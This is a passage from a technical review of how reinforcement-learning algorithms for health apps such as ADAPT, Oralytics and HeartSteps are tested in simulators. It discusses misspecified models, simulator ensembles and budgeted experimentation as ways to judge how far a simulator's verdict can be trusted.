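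The algorithm learns from each patient separately and, unlike a bandit, estimates the later consequences of its choices. In the experts' causal diagram, suggestions affect the outcome in two ways. They make patients walk more and look forward to activity, which improves how patients feel about activity the following week. But too many suggestions make patients engage less with the app. This lowers the app's *perceived utility*, which reduces walking and enthusiasm the next week and worsens the outcome the week after that.

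No sensor measures perceived utility, so the algorithm works with an estimate:

estimate = 0.915 + 0.119 × last week's estimate + 0.318 × page views + 0.232 × wristband wear + 0.905 × daily check-ins

The last two inputs are the share of days the patient wore the wristband and the share of days they completed a check-in. Page views are on a standardised scale. Patients also answer two weekly questions about what they think of the app, but their answers received zero weight in the fit. A patient who checks in every day but finds the app useless would therefore look satisfied. In the simulator, each patient has their own formula for perceived utility, while the algorithm uses this one for everybody.

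The algorithm often lacks the full outcome too. In about half the weeks, the survey has 3 questions instead of 12, and patients may skip it. The algorithm fills these gaps with an estimate based on the short survey, step counts and how much patients look forward to activity.

As in Oralytics, the algorithm's model also omits some features that influence the treatment effect. The simulated effect of a suggestion on walking depends partly on recent page views, wristband wear and the previous day's enthusiasm. The algorithm uses summaries of all three to predict outcomes in general, but not to predict the effect of a suggestion. Liu and colleagues kept the list of effect features short because each patient provides little data.

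### Fitting ADAPT's simulated patients

The simulator uses data from an earlier 12-week trial that randomised similar suggestions with a probability of 0.5. The team kept 28 of the 43 patients who completed the trial, excluding eight for missing data and seven because they already felt so positive about exercise that there was little room for improvement.

For walking, enthusiasm and the weekly outcome, the team fitted models that partly pool data across patients, so the estimates for a patient with few observations also draw on data from the others. The team fitted perceived utility and engagement separately for each patient. These models include the effects of suggestions, so the team did not have to impute those effects, as was necessary for the first Oralytics simulators.

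ADAPT also replaces hard sign constraints with weak priors. In the model of walking, the prior for the average effect of a suggestion has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so there is a 35 per cent probability before fitting that the average effect is negative. The prior for how recent suggestions change that effect is more definite, with a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.04, but the data can still outweigh it. A simulated suggestion can therefore do immediate harm, which the later Oralytics simulators ruled out.

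Simulating 36 weeks from 12 weeks of data also risks runaway feedback, because high perceived utility increases engagement, which increases perceived utility the next week. If a 1-point increase in perceived utility led to an increase of more than 1 point a week later, the simulated patient's score would keep rising until it reached the end of the scale. The team required this multiplier to stay between −1 and 1 for every patient, whether the app always sent suggestions or never did. It applied a similar rule to the weekly outcome.

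To check the fit, the team replayed each patient's actual sequence of suggestions 100 times. On average, the simulated 95 per cent intervals contained 92.7 per cent of a patient's weekly outcomes and 89.9 per cent of the step counts. This is good agreement, but the team had fitted the models to the same data. The team had no comparable test for weeks 13 to 36 and could check only that the simulations remained stable.

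### Only one ADAPT variant beat random sending

The team defined the strength of the simulated effects over the whole trial:

effect strength = (total outcome under a good policy − total with no suggestions) / standard deviation of the total with no suggestions

It calculated this for each simulated patient and averaged the results. The good policy was trained on 5,000 simulated histories per patient, with every weekly outcome visible. The fitted simulator had a strength of 0.479. The team made a weaker version (0.275) by strengthening the harmful route, and a stronger one (0.813) by strengthening the beneficial route. The main text labels the three as roughly 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. These figures are not comparable with the 0.15 and 0.3 in MiWaves, which describe the effect of a single message.

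Liu and colleagues ran 200 simulated trials of 75 patients in each version. They compared five variants of the algorithm with two baseline policies, one that sent at random half the time and one that never sent. All policies faced the same simulated patients and, where possible, the same random draws, and the published confidence intervals are for the paired differences. This is a clear improvement on the Oralytics comparisons. The priors for each simulated patient also excluded that patient's own data.

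The standard algorithm did no better than random sending in any version. Giving less weight to future weeks made it worse, and adding a separate model of each week's value did not help. Two changes to the reward were more informative.

The first, called *shaping*, rewards the algorithm for raising estimated perceived utility:

shaped reward = estimated outcome + 0.9 × next week's utility estimate − this week's utility estimate

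The factor 0.9 is the weight the algorithm gives to each later week relative to the one before. Over successive weeks the added terms almost cancel:

(0.9e₂ − e₁) + 0.9 × (0.9e₃ − e₂) + … = −e₁ + a remainder that shrinks towards zero

Here e₁ is the first week's estimate, which no later suggestion can change. After 36 weeks, the remainder is about 2 per cent of the final estimate. Shaping therefore barely changes which policy is best, even if the estimate of perceived utility is poor. By contrast, a badly chosen Oralytics penalty can make the wrong action look best. But shaping alone did not beat random sending either.

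The second change, *redistribution*, divides each week's reward among its 12 decisions, based on what the patient did after each one. Only the variant with both changes beat random sending. Its advantage was small in the weak and fitted versions and clear in the strong one. The team chose this variant for the trial.

On average, this variant learned very little about timing. In the fitted and strong versions, its probability of sending a suggestion was about 0.53 in the morning and 0.47 in the afternoon. For one simulated patient who responded much better in the morning, the morning probability rose to about 0.71. Learning from one person's weekly outcomes is evidently slow, even with help from the diagram.

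The best-performing variant also relies most on the diagram. It divides the reward using step counts, enthusiasm and engagement, and the simulator generates the weekly outcome through those same variables. If suggestions to real patients work through something else, such as a conversation with a spouse, redistribution could credit the wrong decisions. Running the same algorithm on patients simulated from an altered diagram would test this.

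Like the Oralytics tests, the comparison has no run in which the algorithm is given the normally hidden information, although the simulator already generates the true perceived utility.

### Drinking: the wrong distribution

*Thompson Sampling for Zero-Inflated Count Outcomes with an Application to the Drink Less Mobile Health Study* (2023) concerns an app for people who want to drink less alcohol. The outcomes are counts, and the simulations draw them from eight distributions. An algorithm designed for one distribution is therefore also tested on others, where its reward model has the wrong shape for the noise.

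Suppose a user opens an average of 2 screens after a message. Under a Poisson distribution the variance would also be 2, but if a few people browse for a long time, it could be 10. An algorithm that assumes a Poisson distribution would then overstate the precision of its estimates by more than a factor of two and act on them too confidently, like an Oralytics candidate given too low a noise variance.

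In this example the model of the average may be correct, so more data can still lead to the right policy, unlike when a feature is missing. But the algorithm may stop experimenting before it has enough data. Limits on the sending probability reduce this risk.

Extra zeros can cause a more lasting error. If messages mainly persuade people to open the app at all, the effect of the messages varies with the baseline, as in Oralytics. A model with a single formula for the average may be unable to represent this variation, however much data it has.

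The table compares these simulators with the 2022 Oralytics one. A dash means that the simulator does not focus on that kind of mismatch.

| Simulator | Simulated users | Hidden features | Hidden or misread states | Wrong distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics, 2022 | fitted to each person | weekend effect, share of recent sessions with brushing, day of the study | – | normal noise assumed by linear candidates, but many outcomes are zero |
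| MiWaves | fitted to each person | amount of cannabis, time in the app, weekend, day of the study | recent messages, in variants with habituation | normal noise assumed for a score from 0 to 3 |
| StepCountJITAI | rules with random variation | – | context, habituation and disengagement risk, if researchers choose to hide them | – |
| ADAPT | fitted, with some pooling | some influences on the effect of a suggestion | perceived utility, and the weekly outcome when the full survey is missing | normal noise assumed, but the simulator resamples recorded errors |
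| Count outcomes | generated from eight distributions | – | – | shape of the counts |

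## How far a simulator's verdict can be trusted

Every simulator described so far is itself a wrong model of people. Researchers withhold features from the algorithm on purpose, but the formulas behind the simulated users also contain unintended errors. A candidate algorithm may therefore perform best in simulation because it fits the designers' assumptions about messages, even if a rival would work better for real people.

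Suppose a team tests two candidates over 140 decisions per user. The pooled candidate quickly settles on whichever action is better on average. The individual candidate experiments on each user for 40 decisions, sending a message half the time, and then does what is best for that user. If a message adds 10 seconds of brushing for everyone, the pooled candidate gains 10 seconds per decision and the individual one about 8.6. Now suppose that messages shorten brushing by 10 seconds for 30 per cent of users and still add 10 seconds for the rest. The pooled candidate still sends to everyone and gains an average of 4 seconds per decision, while the individual one gains about 5.6.

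In this example, the individual candidate wins whenever messages harm more than one user in seven. A simulator with a sign constraint has no users whom messages harm, so it will favour the pooled candidate, however carefully the team fitted its baselines. The 2022 Oralytics simulator allowed some harm, and pooling still won. The MiWaves test had a similar weakness, since the version of the algorithm with a constant effect won in a simulator built around a constant effect.

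Many simulators also handle time too simply. Gazi and colleagues point out in their January 2026 survey that these simulators generate the next state and reward from the current state and action alone. The simulated world is therefore *Markovian*, meaning that the past matters only through the present state, and *stationary*, meaning that its rules never change. The Oralytics simulators are less restricted because their users' states include a week of past brushing and some variants add drift or habituation. But the drift follows the day of the study whatever the algorithm does. A real person might form a lasting habit after five weeks of prompts and no longer need them, whereas a simulated user's extra brushing would soon fade once the prompts stopped. A candidate algorithm therefore gains little in the test from building habits.

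The survey adds that researchers have little systematic understanding of how well this way of choosing algorithms works when the population or the technology changes before deployment. It also calls for shared benchmarks with sparse data and changing behaviour.

### Rebuilding the simulator after the trial

Once a trial is over, researchers can fit new simulated users to its participants and repeat the earlier comparisons. When Trella and colleagues did this for Oralytics, pooling again did better, by 0.35 seconds per session. It made no measurable difference for the simulated users who brushed least. The 25th percentile was 43.05 seconds with pooling and 43.02 without, each with a standard error of about 0.09. The original choice to pool was sound for these simulated users, but it mattered very little.

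A real trial could hardly check a difference this small. The gap between the mean and the 25th percentile suggests participants' averages have a standard deviation of about 40 seconds. To detect a difference of 0.35 seconds with 80 per cent power, a simple two-arm trial would need about 200,000 people in each arm. Adjusting for how well people brushed beforehand would reduce that number, but a dental clinic still couldn't recruit enough people.

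Trella and colleagues planned a second phase, a randomised controlled trial, to start in spring 2025. Such a trial can show whether an intervention improves brushing compared with its control condition, but not whether the chosen algorithm was better than the rejected ones, unless it includes them too.

The team also used the rebuilt simulator to check whether the algorithm had really learned when messages work. An estimate can climb steadily during a trial by chance, because random early results influence which messages the algorithm sends next. The check had four steps:

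1. Choose a state, such as a morning after a week of poor brushing.
2. Alter every simulated user so that messages have no average effect in that state, while keeping their effects in other states as close as possible to the fitted ones.
3. Rerun the whole trial 500 times with these users.
4. After each weekly update, divide the algorithm's estimated effect by its uncertainty, and compare the result with the one from the real trial.

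The team repeated this for 16 states, which combined time of day (morning or evening), recent brushing (poor or good), recent messages (few or many) and whether the person had opened the app the day before. In one state, the real estimate rose through the trial as if the algorithm had learned that messages worked there. That state covered mornings for people who had brushed poorly, had received messages at 45 per cent of recent decision times and had not opened the app. The simulations without an effect produced much the same rise, so chance could explain it. The patterns described earlier, in which messages appeared effective in the evening and ineffective in the morning, stood out clearly from the simulations.

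Trella and colleagues judged these comparisons from plots, without a formal threshold or a correction for checking 16 states. The same five weights determine all the estimates, so false alarms in different states are not independent.

The clamp on negative effects gives messages a slightly positive average effect in simulations where they are meant to have none. Suppose that, for one altered user, a message shifts the log-odds of brushing by −0.1 on weekdays and 0.25 at weekends, which averages to zero over the week, as intended. The simulator replaces the negative weekday effect with zero, which raises the average to about 0.07. This makes it harder to show that messages help in a state, and easier to conclude that they don't, so the finding that messages worked in the evening is more secure than the finding that they failed in the morning.

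Rebuilding also leaves other assumptions in place. Someone who used the app daily for five weeks and then abandoned it is simulated as opening it on random days throughout, regardless of the messages they receive.

The trial also produced little evidence about the habituation rule's 80 per cent threshold, even in the full data set, because the message average was at or below 45 per cent at three quarters of decision times.

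Some problems were unrelated to users' behavior. The algorithm's software service went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 participants, and for two days in January 2024, affecting 24. Their phones kept using schedules they had already downloaded. The team had prepared backup rules for such failures, but it could not have learned that it needed them by modeling toothbrushing more accurately.

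### Letting deployments and simulators correct each other

A health app usually goes through several trials, so researchers can use each one to correct the simulator for the next. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, March 2026) sets out a procedure for this. A just-in-time adaptive intervention is a system, such as Oralytics, that uses a person's current situation to decide when to offer support. A *digital twin* is a virtual copy that exchanges information with its real counterpart. The proposed "JITAI-Twin" represents a group of likely users, because the next trial will rarely include the same people.

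Before each deployment, the team draws a diagram of the expected causes and effects, gathers the most relevant earlier data, and identifies how those data differ from what it expects in the upcoming deployment. It then builds a base simulator and variants for the assumptions it doubts. The variants must stay plausible, for example by keeping differences between users above an agreed level. The team uses these simulations to choose an algorithm, deploys it, and updates the simulator with the new data.

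HeartSteps shows why the differences need attention. Its first version was for sedentary adults in Michigan, who wore Jawbone wristbands. The second was for people in Seattle with high blood pressure, who wore Fitbit watches because the Jawbone sensor was no longer available. The second version also gave the algorithm a measure of app engagement that the first study had not collected. For the next version, the team changed the outcome from step counts to how people feel about physical activity. No earlier deployment had recorded those feelings, so the team infers them from prompted and unprompted activity.

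Updating a simulator with data from the last deployment can correct its assumptions about anything that deployment measured, but a new outcome requires new assumptions. For example, the latest HeartSteps simulator makes an assumption about how activity relates to its new outcome. A trial that measures people's feelings directly could correct that assumption, but only for the deployment after the trial.

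JITAI-Twin recommends validating the simulator by testing it on data held back from fitting, checking its overall statistics, and asking experts whether the simulated behaviour makes sense. But it acknowledges that true validation requires data from the upcoming deployment, and by then it is too late to change the algorithm.

They also advise against removing disengaged participants from the data, since future deployments will include such people. Contrary to this advice, the MiWaves and ADAPT simulators each leave out more than a third of the people in their source data, largely because of missing records. A simulator fitted to the people with the most complete records is likely to make any algorithm look better than it will in practice.

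The evidence for the procedure itself is still weak. Each of the published example simulators informed only one deployment, so none has yet completed the full cycle. Testing whether the procedure's steps lead to better decisions remains future work.

### Choosing an algorithm with many simulators

Another approach accepts that limited data cannot identify one correct simulator. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, recommend testing every candidate in a collection of simulators that are all consistent with the data. They give Oralytics as an example of the usual practice, in which a team fits one simulator and picks the winner. (The Oralytics team did use several variants, but it chose them by judgement, not to represent the uncertainty in its fitted weights.)

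The method needs an earlier data set, a way to fit a simulator to it, a list of candidates, and a score such as total reward. The researchers sample the old data set with replacement to make a new one of the same size, so some records repeat and others are left out. They fit a simulator to the new data set, and repeat the process to build a collection of simulators. They then run every candidate in every simulator and choose the candidate with the best average score.

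Averaging over simulators can change which candidate wins when some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose two simulators fit the data equally well. A candidate that experiments little loses 10 points in the first and 100 in the second, while one that experiments more loses 20 in both. A team that fit only the first simulator would choose the candidate that experiments little, but averaged over both simulators, that candidate loses 55 points and the other loses 20.

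Guo and colleagues prove that experimenting too little is the costlier mistake in a simple case with two actions, normally distributed rewards and no state. For Thompson sampling, they vary θ, the noise variance that the algorithm assumes, while the true variance is σ². Over a large number of decisions T, the total loss compared with always taking the better action grows roughly as follows:

If θ is below σ²: loss grows like T^(1 − θ/σ²)

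If θ is at least σ²: loss grows like (2θ / difference between the actions) × log T

An algorithm that assumes twice the true variance eventually loses about twice as much as one that assumes the true value. If it assumes half the true variance, its loss grows like the square root of the number of decisions, T, so 100 times as many decisions produce about 10 times the loss. The same theorem holds for UCB, a stateless relative of LinUCB, where θ controls its allowance for uncertainty.

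In this simple case, choosing by the average over the collection of simulators leads to at least as much experimentation in the long run as choosing by the single fitted simulator, and the loss grows no faster. When the earlier data set is large, the chance is at least about one in four that the single simulator leads to a θ below σ² while the collection leads to one above it.

The Oralytics algorithm also assumes a noise variance, but its limits on the sending probability prevent the worst consequences of setting that variance too low, and the theorem does not describe the algorithm's losses.

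The team also ran simulations with 25 earlier observations and 5,000 new decisions. Using the earlier observations lowered the average loss and made the loss much less variable. For Thompson sampling, the variance fell from 869 to 363.

In a harder test, the researchers had to estimate the physical properties of two simulated walking robots from noisy recordings. The candidates were versions of one learning algorithm that gave different weights to moving forward, staying upright and saving effort. Using 12 simulators instead of one improved the average score for both robots and all three sizes of data set. The gains were between 0.005 and 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, and three of the six were statistically significant. With 20 recordings of the one-legged robot, the average score rose from 0.933 to 0.956 and the 10th percentile from 0.764 to 0.930, so the main benefit there was avoiding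 bad choices.

Both methods had the same number of training runs, so the improvement did not come from extra simulation. An Oralytics-style test could likewise spread its 100 simulated trials over 100 refitted simulators, and the only extra work would be the refitting. The team would resample both the people and the days recorded for each person. Resampling only the people would barely change the average scores, because each simulated trial already draws its users at random. But it would still show how often the winner depends on who happened to join the original study.

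This method assumes that the earlier data and the deployment come from the same environment. That assumption fails for HeartSteps, which changed both its population and its sensors. The method also cannot recover information missing from the data. Every simulator refitted to ROBAS 2 would still take its response to messages from the same imputation formulas, so even if a thousand of them produced the same winner, they could all be wrong about the effect of messages.

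### Paying to find out where the simulator is wrong

An organisation can also keep using a simulator while running small experiments to detect its errors. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, study when this is worthwhile. They consider one operator who runs a set of similar units, such as vending machines. The simulator was accurate when the operator built it, but the distribution of an unrecorded variable, such as local demand, may have changed since.

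The operator starts with the policy that works best in the simulator. Any other action is a *departure*. Before allowing departures, the operator uses the latest version of the simulator to estimate how much value they will lose, and sets a budget for that loss. This gives four strategies:

- **Follow the original policy.** The budget is zero, and the operator never updates the simulator.
- **Adapt passively.** The budget is also zero, but the operator updates the simulator from ordinary records.
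- **Experiment.** With a limited budget, the operator assigns other actions at random to some units for a fixed period.
- **Explore.** With no limit, the algorithm may try other actions on any unit at any time.

No strategy can beat the original policy if nothing has changed, but passive adaptation may miss a change that has occurred. Suppose an untried action starts out 5 units worse than the usual one and improves by 0.1 every day the usual one is in use, so that the two are equal on day 50. An operator who never tries the other action has lost at least 255 units by day 150, compared with the best fixed plan, and at least 1,010 by day 250. Updating the simulator every night would not help, because the records contain no results for the untried action.

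Detecting such a change requires departures, which cost something when nothing has changed. The budget therefore limits how reliably the operator can detect a change:

chance of detection ≤ false-alarm rate + (number of reviews × budget per review) / smallest cost of one departure

Suppose there are 10 reviews, each with a budget of 1 unit, and each departure uses at least 20 units. The chance of detection can then exceed the false-alarm rate by at most 50 percentage points, as long as the simulator still has its original estimates.

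Parikh and colleagues tested the strategies on 999 simulated vending machines over 1,024 days. When stocking mistakes were cheap, no strategy beat the original policy by more than about 3 per cent. When mistakes were expensive and demand had changed at only a few machines, passive adaptation usually did best. Experiments had the clearest advantage when mistakes were expensive and demand had risen at many machines but the ordinary records did not show it. In that case, the median gain over the original policy was 72 per cent for experiments, 51 per cent for passive adaptation and 50 per cent for Thompson sampling.

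When nothing had changed and mistakes caused large losses, experiments usually lost about 2 per cent of the original policy's value compared with passive adaptation, while Thompson sampling lost 87 to 96 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours experiments, because the team chose the experiments' settings using nine of the 25 simulated worlds in each group, while each exploring algorithm had one setting throughout. The simulator was useful for deciding whether to run an experiment and estimating how much value it might lose. But when demand had changed widely and mistakes caused large losses, choosing experiments by their simulated benefit worked no better than choosing them at random.

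The limits on the sending probability in Oralytics already force something similar to exploration. If a message adds 10 seconds, stopping at the upper limit of 0.8 loses 2 seconds per decision on average compared with always sending. A toothbrushing prompt sent at the wrong time also does fairly little harm, unless it drives someone away from the app.

The results do not transfer directly to health apps, because all the data are synthetic. The theory also assumes that one mechanism stays correct and that only the distribution of the hidden variable changes. The passive adaptation in the tests assumes more, because it requires knowing how sales respond under low, medium and high demand. Nobody has an equally reliable account of how a stressed, busy or irritated person responds to a prompt.

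### Which errors each approach can correct

| Approach | Errors it can reduce | When the correction arrives | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild after the trial | wrong baselines and effects, where the trial has enough data | after the trial | assumptions kept in the new formulas |
| Update over several deployments | the same errors, plus changes between deployments | before the next deployment | anything new in that deployment |
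| Use many simulators | overconfidence from a small data set | before the trial | wrong assumptions common to all the simulators |
| Experiment within a budget | outdated estimates for untried actions | during deployment | hidden changes too costly to detect |

If a person became irritated and turned off notifications, a rebuilt simulator would probably blend the weeks before and after the change and represent that person as responding weakly throughout the trial. An updated simulator could represent the change itself if the team started recording notification settings.

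A person who behaved this way would appear in about 64 per cent of the redrawn data sets if they had been one of the 32 people in an earlier study, and in none otherwise. Continuing to send messages at random could reveal that they had stopped working for this person, but a whole trial's data would leave about 10 seconds of uncertainty, so the evidence would probably come too late to help them.
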